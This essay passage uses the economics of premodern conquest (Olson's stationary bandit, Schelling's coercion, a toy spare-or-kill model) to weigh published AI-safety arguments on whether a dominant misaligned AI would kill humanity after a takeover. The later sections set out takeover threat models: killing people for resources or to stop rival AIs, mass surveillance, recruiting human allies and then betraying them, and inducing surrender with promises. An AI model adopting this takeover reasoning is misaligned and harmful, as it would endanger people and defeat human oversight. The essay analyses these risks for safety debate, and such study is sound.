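In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained why a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects might still protect them. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he taxed them every year and bandits soon moved on.

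Olson argues that a roving bandit takes whatever he can, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more over time by taking only part of what people produce, since they have a reason to keep working. His income depends on them, so he has "an incentive to prohibit the murder or maiming of his subjects". Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

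Roman troops helped Herod capture Jerusalem in 37 BC. According to the Jewish historian Josephus, Herod stopped them from sacking the city because they would leave him "king of a desolation". He would have to live on what Jerusalem produced after the soldiers had taken their plunder home.

The argument only works if captives produce more than it takes to feed and guard them. Olson thinks this is why hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves, and it also describes Bai Qi's position at Changping. The ruler must also expect to stay. Olson writes that a ruler with no reason to care about future output becomes a roving bandit again, and that war has a similar effect because he can't be sure which territory he will keep. This fits Genghis's position in Khurasan.

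A commander could be thinking much less far ahead than his state. In 171 BC the troops of the Roman consul Publius Licinius Crassus destroyed Koroneia, in central Greece, and enslaved its people. The Senate restored the population the next year, according to Fachard and colleagues. Crassus's army could profit at once from selling captives, while the Senate had to deal with the Greeks for decades. Thracian mercenaries had even less reason for restraint at nearby Mykalessos in 413 BC, where they looted the houses and temples and slaughtered people throughout the town.

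Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats a settled ruler much like a profit-maximising business, and points to Stalin and Mao. Both held power for decades and presided over millions of deaths among people they could have taxed. A ruler may also fail to see what his subjects are worth. Ögedei expected to keep northern China, but Yelü Chucai had to show him how much its farmers could pay in tax.

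### Schelling and violence held in reserve

Olson explains why a ruler protects people who already obey him, but not how the ruler gets them to obey. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. A conqueror can use brute force to seize land, disarm an army or exterminate a people without their cooperation. He can use coercion, the threat of pain, to make them do something themselves, such as pay tax or hand over weapons. Schelling compares this to an arrest. A policeman can knock a man out, but to get him to walk to jail, the policeman has to use a hold that hurts only when the man resists.

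The power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve". A victor can threaten a population year after year, but only while its people are alive. Rome learned this on a small scale when it executed its hostages from Tarentum.

A threat also needs a believable promise that obedience will prevent the harm. Schelling quotes the instructions Persian commanders gave to envoys they sent to some Greek cities in Ionia, on the west coast of what is now Turkey. The envoys were told to promise first that any city that abandoned its allies would not be harmed. If a city refused, they were then to threaten to enslave its people, castrate its boys and take its land.

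Killing one community can still coerce its neighbours, as Caesar intended at Gomphi. But the neighbours have to believe that they will fare better if they submit, and Rome's treatment of Carthage gave other peoples reason to doubt it. Olson argues that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible because no court or other power can hold him to them, and the same applies to a conqueror's promises.

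### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real city. Suppose a victor expects to hold a city for *T* years. The living population brings in revenue *V* each year and costs *m* to control. Each year there is also a chance *p* of a revolt that would cost *L*. Then

keeping is worth *T* × (*V* − *m* − *pL*).

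If he kills the population instead, he gains *R*, the value of the emptied land, and *D*, the effect on other communities' resistance, but pays *K*, the cost of the killing. *D* is positive if others resist less and negative if they resist more. So

killing is worth *R* + *D* − *K*.

Let *T* be 10 years, *V* 10, *m* 3, *L* 40, *R* 30, *D* 10 and *K* 5. With a 5 per cent chance of revolt each year, the expected loss is 2 a year. Keeping is then worth 10 × (10 − 3 − 2) = 50, and killing is worth 30 + 10 − 5 = 35. If the chance of revolt is 10 per cent, the expected loss rises to 4 a year and keeping is worth 30, which is less than killing. The two are worth the same when the chance of revolt is 8.75 per cent.

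Changing the other numbers produces several of the patterns in the table. If nobody can take over the farms, *R* falls towards zero and killing is worth about 5. If the victor expects to stay for less than seven years, killing is worth more than keeping even at a 5 per cent chance of revolt. If pulling down the walls halves the loss from a revolt, keeping is worth 50 again at a 10 per cent chance. Disarmament helps only while it lasts, and Rome did not expect Carthage's to last.

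The chance of revolt also depends partly on the victor. Livius attributes Athens's recovery after 404 to ill-conceived Spartan policy.

Cleon and Diodotus can be read as disagreeing about *p* and the sign of *D*. Cleon's argument implies a high *p* and a positive *D*. Diodotus trusted the common people, so his *p* is low. He also expected later rebels to hold out longer, so his *D* is negative.

| | Killing deters others (*D* = 10) | Killing makes others resist (*D* = −10) |
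|---|---|---|
| *p* = 5% | Keeping wins, 50 to 35 | Keeping wins, 50 to 15 |
| *p* = 10% | Killing wins, 35 to 30 | Keeping wins, 30 to 15 |

With these numbers, Cleon's case for killing holds only if he is right on both points. His case would be stronger if the emptied land were worth more.

Economists have developed fuller models of the same choice. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarised, institutions limit how groups can share that money, and labour is unproductive. Its data on countries and ethnic groups support the role of oil, gas and diamonds. Unproductive labour means a low *V*, and an oil well can keep producing income without most of the local population. A conqueror who emptied farmland, however, had to find new farmers.

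### Limits of the comparison

Thirteen cases are too few to separate these factors, and they are not a random sample. Four come from the Peloponnesian War. Fachard and Harris, citing Pierre Ducrey's research, note that massacres after sieges were more common in that war than in the centuries after Alexander. Chroniclers also preferred dramatic cases.

A longer list by the historian W. K. Pritchett has 101 enslavements and 46 massacres from archaic and classical Greece. Schwartz finds that it mixes captured soldiers with the populations of captured cities, and includes some killings that were planned but never carried out.

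Nobody recorded *p* or *D*, so a historian who already knows the outcome can always choose values that make the model produce it. The model also gives the victor only two options.

The model leaves out anger. Schelling himself writes that ancient victors often killed for revenge, justice, personal gain or "merely custom". He cites the military writer Lynn Montross, who thought that besiegers released their anger once they were through the walls, after suffering for months without being able to hit back. Schelling's examples are the crusaders' capture of Jerusalem in 1099 and Alexander's capture of Tyre. He adds that the crusaders burned things they might have carried away if they had stopped to think.

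Time to think may have saved some communities. The Athenians changed their minds about Mytilene overnight but condemned Scione at once. Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* estimates that the congress at which Sparta decided to spare Athens took at least two months to arrange and hold. But delay did not always lead to mercy, since Cato had several years to persuade the Senate to destroy Carthage.

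## What these cases suggest about a dominant AI

Several writers on AI have compared a powerful AI system to a conqueror. Most have in mind a takeover, in which AI systems whose aims conflict with their makers' intentions gain effectively all power. They disagree about whether such systems would then kill everyone. Much of the argument is about how much the defeated are worth alive and how dangerous they would be, two questions that also divided Cleon and Diodotus.

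### An AI that does not care

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives two reasons why a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill people if it were completely indifferent to them. First, living things contain energy and materials that it could use for something else. It could also mine asteroids or take the Sun's energy, but it would have no reason to spare life on Earth when it could use all of these. Second, people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this, because they would try to evade the surveillance.

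Richard I at Acre and Genghis in Khurasan had much the same worry, and both were short of men to guard the people they had defeated. A superintelligence might not have that shortage. A commenter on Soares's post argues that several superintelligent AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with a human body.

Soares also doubts that people could survive by being useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and many of those left are alive because people enjoy having them around. An AI that could rearrange matter well enough could make better workers or trading partners from people's atoms. Soares concludes that people would be safe only if the AI cared about them, and he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as getting its aims entirely right.

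### The model without useful labour

In the model of the conqueror's choice, keeping a population is worth *T* × (*V* − *m* − *pL*) and killing it is worth *R* + *D* − *K*. The table shows roughly how each term changes for an AI. The middle column describes an AI that still relies on human workers.

| Term | Premodern conqueror | AI that still needs people | Dominant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V*, yearly value of the living | Usually high | High | About zero |
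| *m*, yearly cost of control | High | High | Close to zero |
| *pL*, expected yearly loss from revolt | Often high | Possibly fatal | Close to zero |
| *R*, value of what killing frees | High if settlers are ready | Low for now | Large, but a tiny share of what it could reach |
| *D*, effect on other communities | Often important | Important | None, if it has no rivals |
| *K*, cost of killing | Modest | Very high | Close to zero |

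In the earlier example, keeping a city was worth 50 and killing its people was worth 35. If the people's labour is worth nothing and the other numbers stay the same, keeping them is worth 10 × (0 − 3 − 2) = −50. Dwarkesh Patel makes much the same point in his 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, and credits it to his guest, the researcher Carl Shulman. Patel says that colonisers could not simply kill everyone because the population made up much of a region's value, but that an AI would not have this reason to hold back.

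Shulman answered, "That depends," and compared competing AIs to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that attacks a neighbour may die in the fight, and even if it wins, it removes only one of many rivals. A damaging fight leaves both sides worse off than the lions that stayed out of it. This might restrain an AI with rivals, but it would protect people only as long as fighting them would seriously harm the AI.

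Control might also become very easy. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted much better-armed American forces. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from easily suppressing an insurgency. An AI might not accept such limits. It would also have abundant labour for surveillance, and the world already has billions of smartphones with cameras and microphones. Esarhaddon had to rely on his subjects to inform on each other, which an AI might not need to do.

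If controlling people takes no effort and revolt is hopeless, keeping them is worth zero in the example instead of −50. If *D* and *K* also disappear, killing them is worth *R*. The terms that decided most of the historical cases are then gone, which leaves the AI's use for Earth's resources and its own wishes about people, which the model left out. These wishes can be written as *W*, the value the AI places on people staying alive, which is negative if it would rather they died. A dominant AI spares people if *W* is greater than *R*.

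The record of premodern conquest is weak evidence about how likely a dominant AI would be to kill the people it defeated. It shows how victors behaved when they needed taxes, feared revolts and wanted to impress their neighbours. It includes no victor who needed nothing from the defeated and had nothing to fear from them.

### How cheap it would be to spare people

In a comment below Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. The main drawback of sparing them is delay, because an AI that wanted to expand as fast as possible would have to slow down to keep Earth habitable. Christiano thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

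*R* would therefore be huge by human standards but tiny compared with what the AI could get elsewhere. If all its future resources were worth a billion, *R* would be 1 or less, and a *W* of 2 would be enough to save people. Christiano concludes that even very weak preferences, for or against humans, would matter more than the resources. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend far more on the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

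In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the argument that an AI would spare humanity because it would lose very little by doing so. An AI that was collecting all of the Sun's light would lose only about 4.5 ten-billionths of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault would not send a stranger $77 just because the stranger asked.

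The example shows that those who could easily help still need a reason to do so, which Christiano does not deny. Rich people refuse most strangers but give money to causes they like, so the question is whether an AI would care about people in a similar way. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85 per cent. The AIs might have picked up some concern for people in training, or might expect other powerful beings, such as aliens, to reward them for sparing people. A reader who commented below the post put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with only about 1 per cent for concern learned in training. Both estimates are based on little more than intuition.

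Christiano also assumes that an AI would think of the resources needed to keep people alive as a share of what it had. People often think this way, and give more to charity as they become richer. But a billionth of everything an AI could eventually reach might be a whole galaxy. An AI that liked having people around, but slightly preferred what it could do with another galaxy, would let them die no matter how much it already had.

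When Alexander destroyed Thebes, he acted on a small preference by sparing the descendants of the poet Pindar, which required almost no sacrifice from him. This fits Christiano's view that a ruthless conqueror can still act on preferences that are easy to satisfy. But Alexander's admiration for Pindar did not help most Thebans. Soares has a similar worry that an AI that cares a little about "something kinda like humans" might replace humans with an improved imitation. He would still count that as killing them.

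### Death as a by-product

Greenblatt thinks that an AI with full power and no motive to spare people would probably kill them as a side effect of its industry, which might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. Christiano also thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than an AI that encloses the Sun.

The damage an AI's industry might do as a side effect has no close premodern match. Armies caused famines by eating or burning crops, but a ruler who wanted tribute had a reason to stop them, and no army could make a continent uninhabitable. The closest case is smallpox in Mexico, which killed many people on all sides during the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spanish commander, Hernán Cortés, neither planned it nor could have stopped it. An AI could presumably foresee what its industry would do and limit the damage, if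 it wanted to.

Obedience would not protect people from this kind of death. The people of Nur opened their gates to Genghis and survived because he wanted their taxes. People who did everything an AI told them would still die if it made the air unbreathable or the temperature unbearable.

Even an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might not keep Earth as it is. Greenblatt suggests that it could destroy the natural environment and house people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might be cheaper still. (He counts scanning as death unless the person would accept it on reflection.)

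A slight wish to spare people might also fail to save anyone. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AIs might be racing to expand, and any that slowed down for people's sake would fall behind. Or the AI might never act on the wish, as human organisations are bad at acting on very minor priorities. Greenblatt estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that a small motive would not be enough.

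Competing AIs could in principle agree to slow down together, but they might not include people in the agreement. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could cooperate with each other and leave humans out. There is a human precedent for this, since British and French soldiers shared a code of honour that did not protect Indian garrisons. The supplement also argues that a single AI might come to dominate all the rest.

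### Estimates of the death toll

If a takeover happens, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive at the time to die and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He adds up three causes of extinction. Industrial expansion contributes a 15 per cent chance, and an active wish to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, contributes 4 per cent. The takeover itself, including any killing afterwards to hold on to power, adds 5 per cent if industry has not already killed everyone. In the roughly 75 per cent of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, bringing expected deaths to about half of everyone alive.

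Greenblatt and Christiano both think a weaker AI would be more likely to kill large numbers of people during a takeover, because it would find it harder to ensure victory otherwise. Premodern history supports this claim better than any other in the debate. Victors who could easily control the defeated had less reason to kill them than Bai Qi had at Changping.

But a weak AI might also have a reason for restraint. Greenblatt notes that it could need human allies for a time, and killing fewer people might help it keep them. Xiang Yu had reasons both to spare and to kill the Qin army, which he first enlisted and then massacred.

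In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin doubts that an AI would kill around half of humanity and leave the rest. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, so few fall in between. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options as coolly as Greenblatt supposes, since current systems that defy people often seem confused or malicious.

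Levin's overall odds include futures without a takeover. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He separately estimates that about 89 per cent of people would die if AI took over. These figures are consistent if AI takes over in the last two outcomes but not the first, and about half of people die in the middle one, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. If so, nearly all of Levin's hopeful futures are ones without an AI takeover.

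Premodern victors often stopped short of killing everyone because they could sell or employ the people they spared. A dominant AI might have no use for anyone, which makes Levin's gap in the middle more plausible than the historical pattern suggests.

His point about resistance also has some support. The Carthaginians fought even after disarming, but only once Rome had plainly told them to leave their city. People might not recognise a slower danger until they had lost the means to resist it.

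### An AI that still needs people

The comparison with conquest works much better for an AI that still depends on people to supply its electricity, make its chips and repair its machines. Such an AI would have something to gain from a bargain and something to lose in a fight, as most premodern victors did.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Goldstein, analyses AIs with roughly human-level power. It excludes much stronger systems because models of strategic conflict have no application "to humans who step on ant-hills". It starts from a standard theory of war, in which fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, so there is usually some division both would prefer to war. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

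Goldstein expects both problems to be severe because AI abilities are hard to measure and may grow quickly. An AI that accepted a fair bargain one year could be strong enough to break it the next. Khurshah's bargain with Hülegü likewise lasted only as long as Hülegü needed him.

People and AIs would also find it harder to agree on limits to violence. Goldstein argues that enemies can settle on rules, such as how to treat prisoners, when each side has similar things to protect. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory. Taking hostages might not work against them either. Shulman suggests that an AI may care little whether any single copy of itself survives, because training constantly creates and destroys copies. People could then end up giving hostages without being able to take any.

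Shulman also expects that an AI might openly treat those who surrendered better than those who resisted, and that many people, or whole states, could submit as a result. Caesar did this in Thessaly, at Gomphi and Metropolis. Shulman adds that an AI's promises of good treatment might be true, but people would have difficulty telling. The other Thessalian towns could at least see how Caesar had treated Metropolis, but they couldn't know what he would want from them ten years later. People who surrendered to an AI would also be unable to know what it would later want from them.

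A conqueror's allies can end up subjugated too, as happened in Mexico. According to Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Shulman uses the same example to argue that people might do much of the work of subjugating humanity for an AI, as each group pursued its own interests.

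Kokotajlo mainly asks whether a small force can conquer a much larger society, not how it treats the people afterwards. He concludes that it occasionally can, even without a large lead in technology. He writes that he is not a historian and that he finds the cases suggestive about AI, but that they prove nothing. They are better evidence that a takeover is possible than of how many people would survive one.

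In a January 2026 essay, the economist James Miller lists precedents for thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong, including the Spanish conquests and the British colonisation of Australia. He chose his examples to illustrate dangers, so they can't show how often a stronger society spared a weaker one. But Australia may be a closer match for a dominant AI than most premodern conquests. By Miller's account, the settlers took the land, devastated the Aboriginal population and treated its institutions as negligible. In the model's terms, they valued the land far more than the people living on it.

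Miller also compares AIs to hired soldiers who turn on their employers. When Carthage tried to cut the wages of its foreign troops after its first war with Rome, they rebelled and came close to capturing the city. Unlike the conquest stories, this comparison allows for the fact that an AI would start out working for people, much as Arminius and the Italian allies who rebelled in the Social War had first fought for Rome.

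Goldstein's proposals resemble the citizenship Rome offered the Italians during the Social War. He suggests slowing the growth of AI abilities and giving AI systems their own territory or a place in democratic institutions, so that they would have less reason to fight. But nobody yet knows whether a misaligned AI would want anything people could safely give it.
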